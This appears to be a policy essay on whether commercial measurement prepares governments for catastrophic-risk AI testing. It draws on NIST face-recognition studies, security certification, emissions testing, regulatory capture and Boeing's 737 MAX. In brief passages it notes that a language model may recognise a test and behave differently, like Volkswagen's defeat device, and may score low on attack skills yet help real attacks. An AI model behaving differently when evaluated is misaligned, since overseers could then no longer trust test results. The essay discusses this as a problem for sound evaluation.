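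The size of these ratios matters most when police or border officers search a large collection of faces. In a simple model, the software compares a face with each person on file separately, so the chance of at least one wrong match rises with the number of people on file. An attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts in the same way. With 10,000 strangers on file, a false match rate of one in a million gives a 1% chance of a wrong match, and a rate 100 times higher gives a 63% chance. Not every search algorithm works this way, and some of the algorithms that developers submitted for searching had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

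Grother and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They did not investigate why the differences arose, and they used no images from the internet or video surveillance. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other photographs they used country of birth as a rough substitute and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

### How much NIST reused

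NIST reused most of the apparatus. The work was also less new than its publicity suggested, since NIST had known about broad effects of age and sex since 2003 and had reported demographic results for some algorithms about once a month since 2017.

| Part of the study | Already in the programme | New or larger in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Developers had submitted them for performance tests | Nothing |
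| Error measures | False positives and false negatives at a threshold | Separate rates for many more groups, and a comparison between them |
| Photographs | Smaller sets of mugshots and visa photographs | Four large collections, with sex and age on record |
| Permission to publish | A condition of taking part | Nothing |
| Reporting | Regular results for each algorithm | 17 annexes, with results on bias for each algorithm |

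NIST has continued to test for demographic differences. Its *FRTE Demographics* ranks individual algorithms by several measures of inequality and lists a second report from 2022. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest age-estimation programs. Differences remain in face recognition. One of Grother's 2026 slides shows an algorithm whose false positive rate for young men ranges from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born.

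The effect on policy is harder to trace. NIST's Charles Romine presented the findings to two House committees in early 2020. Washington State passed a law that March requiring vendors to let outsiders test their services for unfair differences between groups, although legislators had been working on it before the study was published. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of face recognition to American police in June 2020, but the protests after the murder of George Floyd explain the timing better. Members of Congress proposed a federal moratorium that month, but it did not pass. An international standard for measuring differences between groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10, followed in 2024.

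Both sides of the debate could use the numbers. Civil liberties groups pointed to the factor of 100, while the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasised that the most accurate software had "undetectable" differences. Grother and colleagues note that nobody had formally specified how much difference is too much for any use of biometrics, so the study couldn't settle that question. They also admit that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce false negatives overall. Publishing data on bias gave developers a weaker reason to change than the main ranking did, so NIST planned new measures that would reward equal false positive rates.

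### Security certification, a mixed case

Certifying security products is closer to catastrophic-risk testing in that the tester has to think about an attacker. It relies partly on an accreditation system first built for ordinary commercial goods. NIST has accredited private laboratories since the 1970s, at first to test goods such as thermal insulation and later to test security products.

Those laboratories work under two main schemes. NIST and Canada's signals intelligence agency started the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995 to check encryption hardware and software against FIPS 140, a US federal standard. The Common Criteria, an international standard that several governments developed in the 1990s from their own earlier standards, covers a wider range of products, from smart cards to operating systems. In both schemes the manufacturer pays the laboratory, which raises some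 of the same objections as aircraft certification. A government body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

Under the Common Criteria, much of a laboratory's work is conformity assessment, which means checking that a product has the security functions its documents describe. The laboratory also looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. It rates each attack by how much time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it requires. A product passes at a given level if an attacker with the corresponding resources couldn't carry out any of the attacks the laboratory found. AI testers could use the same kind of rating, because they would then have to say which attacker a result applies to.

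Certification finds faults. In an early survey of 164 cryptographic modules, NIST reported that laboratories had discovered security flaws in 80 during testing. Manufacturers had chosen to submit these modules, presumably believing the modules were ready.

The work has been slow and expensive. Manufacturers reported spending $1 million or more on some evaluations in the 1990s. By 2006, a mid-level Common Criteria evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take a year or two. GAO reported that year that a shortage of government reviewers threatened further delay, and that the US scheme had no performance measures to show whether it made products safer. More recently, cryptographic modules have waited over a year for government review. A manufacturer that changes a certified module may need to have it retested, so buyers sometimes have to choose between the certified version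 and the one with the latest security fix.

The known failures include products with very demanding certificates:

- **2010.** Researchers at the German company SySS unlocked encrypted USB drives from several manufacturers, although the drives had FIPS 140 certificates. The encryption was sound. The flaw was in the password software on the computer, which lay outside what the laboratory had tested.
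- **2017.** Researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that certified chips from Infineon generated weak keys, from which an attacker could work out the secret key. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.
- **2024.** Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from other Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had survived 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

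When the United States responded to the cost of evaluations, the attack testing became shallower. From about 2009 the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the US side of the Common Criteria, moved from graded levels of scrutiny to fixed requirements and tests for each type of product. Evaluations became faster and easier to repeat. But evaluators now rely heavily on already public flaws when they search for vulnerabilities, and a fixed test is unlikely to find a new kind of attack. European smart-card laboratories continued to do more open-ended attack work, which cost more, but they still missed the flaw that Roche found.

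NIST's neutrality suffered too. In 2006 it standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built in a secret way to predict the generator's output. NIST advised against using it that September and later removed it from the standard. An AI testing centre that depends on intelligence agencies for expertise, as CAISI partly does, could similarly lose developers' trust, especially if those agencies want to use the weaknesses it finds.

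### Would the same conversion work for catastrophic risk?

The face recognition case went smoothly for several reasons. NIST already had the software and permission to publish results, and other agencies had photographs with the necessary records attached. The harm was a type of error NIST already counted, and NIST needed no new law to count it separately for each group. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's conditions of high discretion and weak vetoes, although the new reports are partly layering because the old rankings continued beside them.

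Developers could still decline to be tested. Amazon had not submitted its face recognition service, which some police forces used, to NIST, so the largest public study of bias in face recognition did not cover one of the most controversial products. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so developers of the most capable AI models can decline too. They have a stronger reason to do so, because a finding that a model helps people make weapons could hurt sales more than a middling rank would.

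Counting is a more basic difficulty. NIST could tell from government records whether two photographs showed the same person. Those records contain some mistakes, such as one person enrolled under two names, but they are good enough to measure rare errors cheaply. A set of 10,000 photographs of different people yields

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

pairs of strangers, enough to estimate a false positive rate of one in a million, although pairs that share a photograph are not fully independent. No comparable archive of AI-assisted catastrophes exists, and nobody wants one. A tester has to count something else, such as correct answers to hazardous questions or steps completed in a safe laboratory exercise, and then argue that it predicts the harm. The laboratory trial of novices in biology got one result on the core tasks from each of its 153 participants,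 after eight weeks.

Face recognition software also stays the same during a test. Grother and colleagues ran the algorithms exactly as developers had submitted them, and each one returned a score. They recommend presenting the pairs of faces in random order so that an algorithm can't infer from the sequence which pairs match. That precaution is enough for a program that only compares faces. But even when the questions are shuffled, a language model can infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and may then behave differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

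NIST's newer work on faces comes closer to testing against an adversary. Since 2020 it has published tests of software that detects morphs, which are single images blended from two people's faces so that both can use one passport. Grother reports that software given only the suspect photograph can work well on morphs made by a method it was trained on, but doesn't generalise to other methods. Detection generalises better when the software can also compare the photograph with a live picture of the traveller. An AI tester who could examine a model's internal workings, or compare the model with an earlier version, might gain a similar advantage over one who sees only its answers. Neither would be a black-box test, so developers would have to share more than they do under NIST's agreements on face recognition.

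Secrecy also makes it harder for an institution to earn trust. NIST published its charts on bias, so any developer or critic could look up a particular algorithm. A tester can't publish working instructions for an attack, so outsiders have to accept more of its findings without checking them. For decades, security laboratories have shown full reports to a government reviewer and published only a summary. CAISI could do the same, but it would need reviewers who understand the dangerous subject and did not run the test.

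## Can early commercial tests lock in the wrong measures?

NIST could add results on bias to its face recognition tests without giving up the old rankings. Changing course is harder when a test that everybody uses turns out to measure the wrong thing. The test may stay in use because companies, buyers and officials have built so much around it. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices become hard to reverse because later investment builds on them. For example, Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that over half of the world's railway routes use a track width that George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts, although engineers have usually favoured wider track.

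If AI testing went the same way, commercial measurement could leave governments with tests that make it harder to adopt the ones they need. It might then not even be better than building nothing.

### How a worse test can keep its lead

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of the process. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer each technology. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. At first the lead goes back and forth, depending on who arrives. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so its lead keeps growing.

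In Puffert's numerical version of the model, each buyer values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, all later buyers choose it. The winner depends on small early accidents, so nobody can predict it from the buyers' preferences. In other versions of the model, the winner can be the worse technology for everyone.

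A test can have increasing returns too. As more firms use it, there are more scores to compare, and it becomes easier to find staff who can run it and buyers who recognise the result. Suppose each adopter values a test at its quality plus 0.1 for every existing user. Test A, with quality 5 and 40 users, is worth 9. Test B, with quality 8 and no users, is worth 8. The next adopter picks A, which makes A worth 9.1 to the one after. If A had started with fewer than 30 users, that adopter would have picked B.

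All the users would be better off if they switched to B together. If the 40 users were on B instead of A, B would be worth 12 to the next adopter. But a firm that switches alone gives up a test worth about 9 for one worth 8. A government could end the lock-in by requiring everyone to switch at once.

It could also pay people to switch, but a subsidy of 0.5 changes nothing, because B is then worth 8.5 and A is still worth 9. A subsidy of just over 1 wins the next adopter. B then has a user, so the adopter after that needs only a little over 0.9, and so on. If B starts a gap $g$ behind, closing the gap this way costs about

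$$\frac{g\,(g+0.1)}{0.2}$$

in total, which is 5.5 when $g$ is 1. If the government waits until A has 100 users, $g$ is 7 and the bill is about 249, or 45 times as much. Arthur likewise concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it early, though he adds that governments often can't tell which technology will turn out better.

Making the two tests compatible, where possible, is cheaper than subsidising B or ordering its use. If testers can convert scores on B to A's scale, A's 40 users count towards the value of both tests. B is then worth 12 and A 9, so the next adopter picks B without a subsidy or an order. CAISI's combined ability scale works somewhat like this, since a new benchmark can be added if enough of the same models take the old and new tests.

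The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that bad lock-in happens often. In Puffert's summary of their argument, people who foresee a bad outcome have reasons to avoid it. The owner of a better product can sell it below cost until it catches on, and recover the losses later. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at only 2–6%. Puffert replies that the important cases are those where nobody can foresee which choice will prove better.

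That reply fits AI testing well, because the abilities that testers need to measure keep changing. Selling below cost also doesn't help much with risk tests. A company might recover its early losses on a popular commercial benchmark, but a test of whether an AI can help with weapons has few paying customers.

### Why governments switch late

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) extends the model to politics. Arthur named four sources of increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's wish to back the likely winner. Pierson argues that laws and public institutions have all four, and that governments are worse than markets at leaving a bad path.

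Unlike a failing company, a failing agency usually has no competitors to lose customers to. Its results are also hard to measure, so its mistakes may go unnoticed. Politicians would bear the burden of a change now, while the benefits might come after they have left office. Legislators also deliberately make some rules hard for their opponents to reverse.

Governments do have one advantage because they can order everyone to switch. Pierson's example is Britain's change to metric units, which would have been hard to achieve through the market. But he calls it a modest case, because switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting people to do it together. The example of tests A and B also assumes that switching is fairly cheap and that coordination is the main problem. If the users of A also had to retrain their staff and repeat years of tests, they would resist an order to switch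 much more.

### The car test that drifted away from the road

Vehicle emissions testing is probably the closest real case of a test that stayed in use after it stopped being accurate. From the 1990s the European Union measured cars on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory. Buyers used the results to compare fuel consumption, and many governments based car taxes on them. In 2009 the EU also set binding limits on new cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, as measured in the laboratory, with penalties for makers that exceeded them.

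*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official CO2 figures with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars in 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39%. The official average fell by 30% over the period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but real emissions fell by only about 10%, so more than 60% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

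Some of the widening gap came from equipment such as air conditioning, which drivers use but laboratories switched off. Most of it came from carmakers tuning their cars to the test and using its loopholes, according to the studies that Tietge and colleagues cite. For example, laboratories set their rollers to imitate air and tyre resistance using figures that the carmakers supplied, and independent testers measured higher resistance. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a redesigned model.

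Carmakers therefore had a financial reason to keep the old test, because a carmaker that reported realistic figures would have had to spend more than its rivals to meet the same CO2 limit. But the test alone may not explain the size of the gap. ICCT (2017), a report by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation, found that the gap also grew in the United States and Japan, though more slowly than in the EU.

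The EU began to phase in a new laboratory test in September 2017 and made it compulsory for all new cars a year later. By then the ICCT had been publishing evidence of the gap for five years. The gap had stopped growing after 2015, possibly because carmakers had few loopholes left. Tietge and colleagues expected the new test to be more realistic but still leave a substantial gap.

### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

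Makers could widen the CO2 gap while staying largely within the rules, but Volkswagen broke the law on another pollutant, nitrogen oxides. Its diesel cars had software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. According to the US government's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that there were about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and that they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving.

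The researchers who exposed the cars had set out to show that clean diesel was feasible. Road measurements in Europe had found high emissions from diesel cars, and the ICCT wanted to give European legislators evidence from cars sold under strict American limits. The ICCT requested the work in November 2012, and a West Virginia University team ran the tests from March to May 2013, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

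Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). A California state laboratory also tested two of the cars for them on the official American test cycle. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

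| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, averaging six times the limit. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a short motorway check could have missed the problem. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

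They delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers didn't admit to the software until 3 September 2015, when they told California's regulators. The EPA issued its violation notice two weeks later and added screening for such software to its checks within another week. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

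The scandal was only partly responsible for Europe's move to road testing. ICCT (2014) shows that a European Commission working group was already preparing road tests a year before the scandal broke. Member states agreed to phase them in only in October 2015, according to *Timeline of Events*, a Commission chronology, and the tests became compulsory for nitrogen oxides from most new cars in September 2019. The evidence alone had prompted the preparations, but the timing of the agreement suggests that the scandal helped to complete them.

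New tests can go wrong too. In 2019, the EU's auditors warned that carmakers might find ways around the new emissions tests and that independent organisations might be unable to afford them, according to Agence Europe's *EU post-Dieselgate legislation is an improvement, not a panacea*.

The Volkswagen case is mixed evidence for the transfer argument, because the instruments and skills transferred to a new purpose but the official procedure didn't. That procedure stayed in use while it grew less accurate. Portable measuring equipment made it possible to detect the cheating, and the researchers checked that equipment against a laboratory's by running both on one car. The cars tested on the road had also passed the official cycle in the laboratory, which made it much harder for Volkswagen to blame the road results on hills or traffic.

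Emissions testing had a protective purpose from the start, so lock-in isn't limited to commercial tests. A government that funded catastrophic-risk testing directly could also get stuck with the first measures it chose.

### Benchmark questions and test formats

How much of this applies to AI depends on which part of a test might become locked in. The questions in a benchmark seem the least likely to, because they become too easy as AI systems improve. Esposito and Zhang use the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019 on which AI systems passed the human score within 18 months. In the example of tests A and B, this saturation lowers A's quality, and once its quality drops below 4, its 40 users are no longer enough to keep it in use. Developers of the best models also want harder tests, since they can't show progress on a test where every rival already scores near the maximum.

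Early commercial tests could lock in a kind of test even though AI benchmarks last only a year or two, because testers can replace the questions and keep the format. GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three successive language benchmarks, all consist of written questions with known answers that software can score. A government could buy a new benchmark of this kind every year without learning whether a model helps a novice do laboratory work.

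Money may push in the same direction, since hard questions cost so much more to write. Esposito and Zhang add that the producer of a benchmark captures only a fraction $\alpha$ of its value to society. A private producer stops investing when

$$\alpha \times \text{marginal social benefit} = \text{marginal cost},$$

which is too early, because $\alpha$ is below 1. The shortfall is probably worst for risk tests, where the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to everyone and the test has few buyers.

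Formats and tools show more of the increasing returns that Arthur described. A laboratory that has written hundreds of tasks for Inspect, and trained its staff on it, has good reason to write the next task for Inspect too. But Inspect is open source, and programmers can write converters that let its tasks run in other software. That compatibility makes lock-in easy to escape, so the software itself is a minor worry.

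The habit of using short, automatically scored tasks could be harder to give up. CAISI's first draft guide to running evaluations and the guide from the international network of testing bodies both covered only tests of that kind. Contractors will learn whatever the guides describe, and officials will get used to results that arrive in days. But CAISI has since drafted guidance on uplift studies, so the early emphasis on automated benchmarks hasn't stopped it from covering slower methods. A government that had guidance on both kinds of test but paid only for the quick ones would be a better sign of lock-in.

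### Written standards and agency mandates

Standards change much more slowly than benchmarks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard, and then reviews it at least every five years. If benchmarks last 18 months, a standard that named one could be two generations out of date on publication and five by its first review. Committees can avoid this by specifying a process, such as how a company should choose its tests, but a company may then be able to comply without running a demanding test.

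The record for AI is short, but it mostly supports the worry:

- ISO and its partner body published their main standards on AI risk and AI management in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues were still treating them as the existing standards in 2026, although committees had largely written them before general-purpose models and with narrower systems in mind.
- The European Commission asked in May 2023 for the technical standards whose lateness later led the EU to postpone its duties on high-risk systems.
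- NIST published its voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023, two years after Congress required it, and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

NIST finished the supplement in 18 months, perhaps because a single agency writing voluntary guidance doesn't need the agreement of dozens of national committees. It has been much slower with standards that companies need certificates for. FIPS 140-2, its standard for encryption products, dates from 2001. NIST began work on a replacement in 2005 and published it in 2019.

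Slow revision doesn't prove lock-in, since a committee may leave a standard alone because it still works. A standard becomes hard to replace as auditors train in it, companies pay for certificates, and laws refer to it by name. Companies can already get certified against the 2023 standard on AI management. A company that has paid to follow NIST's guidance on AI risk, perhaps for the legal defence that Texas offers, has a reason to oppose a replacement that would make it start the work again.

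How hard an agency's mandate is to change depends largely on who wrote it. CAISI's mandate rests on no statute of its own, so it has been too easy to change. If Congress writes the centre into law, Pierson's account will apply more strongly. Under H.R. 9363, a later Congress that wanted to give the centre's director enforcement power would first have to repeal the ban on it. Officials couldn't avoid the ban through institutional conversion, because they can't reinterpret a statute to give themselves a power it expressly denies them.

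The bill's five-year limit would at least force Congress to reconsider the centre. The EU addresses the problem more directly for cars. New cars must carry meters that record their real fuel use, and the Commission must report every year how far that use differs from the official figures. An AI testing mandate could include a similar duty to compare test results with how models behave in use. Catastrophes are too rare to provide the comparison, but lesser incidents, such as a model helping with a real cyberattack after scoring low on attack skills, would show that test results were diverging from real behaviour.

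## Does reliance on industry weaken later risk testing?

Comparing test results with real behaviour helps only if the testers are free to publish embarrassing results. CAISI relies on developers for access to their unreleased models, and its mandate includes serving those developers. Some critics expect this to end in regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public bodies away from the public interest. A government might then pay for years of commercial measurement and end up with testers reluctant to report that a domestic company's model is dangerous.

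### What counts as capture

The suspicion that regulators come to side with industry is almost as old as federal regulation in the United States. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

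They think many claims of capture rest on evidence of this quality, and they set a harder test. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest required, in a form that other people could show to be wrong
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

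Neither a motive nor a benefit to industry is enough to prove capture, since good regulation can benefit an industry too. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real capture. They consider the old Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market the closest case to passing, but even that lacks full proof of the test's third part.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. In the transfer argument, weak capture of a testing body would lower $t$, the share of readiness that commercial measurement yields as a by-product. Strong capture would make $t$ negative, for example because officials trusted a reassuring test that was wrong. Therefore,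 only strong capture would refute the modest claim that commercial measurement is better than building nothing.

Classic capture protects established companies by keeping competitors out. Corrosive capture, as Carpenter and Moss call it, makes rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. Either could affect AI testing, for instance if only the largest companies could afford the tests, or if no model ever failed one.

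Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of capture in American AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, they interviewed 17 policy experts about which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies pursue them. The experts worried mostly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. They named these channels of influence most often:

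| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

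This evidence shows how informed people think influence works, but not that any policy changed, so it bears mostly on the third part of the test. Newer work hasn't provided that evidence either. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own evaluation frameworks can influence the law, but their argument is also mainly conceptual.

### Four ways dependence could weaken a test

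**Access.** Developers let outsiders test their models at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Suppose a developer gains $b$ from a government test, in credibility and free advice, and loses $L$ if the test produces a damaging finding, which happens with probability $q$. It cooperates only if

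$$b \ge qL.$$

If $b$ is 2 and $L$ is 40, the developer will accept at most a 5% chance of a damaging finding. If a thorough test would produce one 20% of the time, either the developer will refuse it or the tester will make it less thorough. A penalty of 6 for refusing would make the thorough test acceptable. Developers with the most worrying models have the highest chance of a damaging finding, $q$, so they would drop out first, and the remaining results would make the industry look safer than it is.

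Companies have been slow to give access. In November 2023, leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain that governments should help test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet let the UK's institute do so. But there seems to be no public case of a developer withdrawing access from CAISI to punish it for a result. Outsiders might not hear of one, since the agreements are confidential and CAISI would want the access back.

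*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes rapidly, resources are concentrated, and companies know more than officials, who have to get their expertise from the companies that dominate the field. Some experts do hold roles in both government and industry. For example, Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is among the candidates for scientific adviser to a planned industry standards body, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by The Information. Few people know this field well, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and it isn't evidence that anybody has biased a test.

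Relying on companies for test ideas is less worrying for catastrophic risk than for other harms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, companies left to themselves would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, what it can do in cyber, biology and chemistry, and whether people can control it. The article calls these measures narrow because they leave out leaks of personal data, among other things, but they cover most of what a catastrophic-risk tester wants to know. The companies are more likely to influence how hard the tests are and what score counts as dangerous.

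An agency that has to show its value to industry may avoid publishing findings that industry would not welcome. In late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its UK counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After its mandate changed in 2025, its detailed public assessments were mostly of Chinese models. It did publish GPT-5.5's score for attack skills, but presented it as the American score against which DeepSeek looked weak. A high score for attack skills could equally be a warning about GPT-5.5.

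That pattern fits the worry, but it has other explanations. CAISI had been ordered to assess Chinese models, and anyone can publish findings about an open-weight model without breaching an agreement. The pattern would also count as capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if American companies had pressed for it.

Reliance on industry income mostly affects private evaluators, because Congress funds CAISI. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. There is no evidence that the score was false, but until the disclosure, people who relied on the benchmark lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

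Stronger evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

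### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is the best-documented case of a safety regulator relying on the industry it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to the FAA. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which the company chose and managed them. An FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

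Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The House Transportation Committee found in its final report on the MAX (2020) that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

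MCAS originally worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The system relied on a single sensor. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA later agreed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known of the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training had not. Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from about a third to almost nine tenths.

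In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing, or its employees checking the design on the FAA's behalf, had told the FAA about the session.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Indonesia's investigators blamed several things, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and a repair shop's failure to calibrate it correctly. The FAA estimated in December that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX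 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

The evidence for capture varies by decision. The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is easy to apply because the FAA's duty was safety. On MCAS, Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, so those officials may not have been captured. Other findings fit capture better. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who checked designs for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

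Not all the official reviews condemned delegation. A committee that the Transportation Department appointed reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had helped make American aviation very safe. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion more in funding. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who pressure those employees can face penalties.

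Another common remedy is to separate the job of regulating an industry from the job of promoting it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Interior Department broke up its offshore oil agency after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. But in 1996 Congress had already removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Separation may make an agency more willing to look for problems, but it doesn't give the agency more engineers.

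The case should worry AI testers because delegation left so few officials who could see how the parts of the design fitted together. CAISI is better placed in that its own staff run its tests, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's power to refuse to certify an aircraft.

### The White House accord and self-regulation

Testing by the companies themselves, with checks on top, is the approach that the White House chose in September 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

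1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives reports from the auditors.

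The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". None of the layers includes a government tester. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, which might or might not involve testing the model.

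*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay these auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

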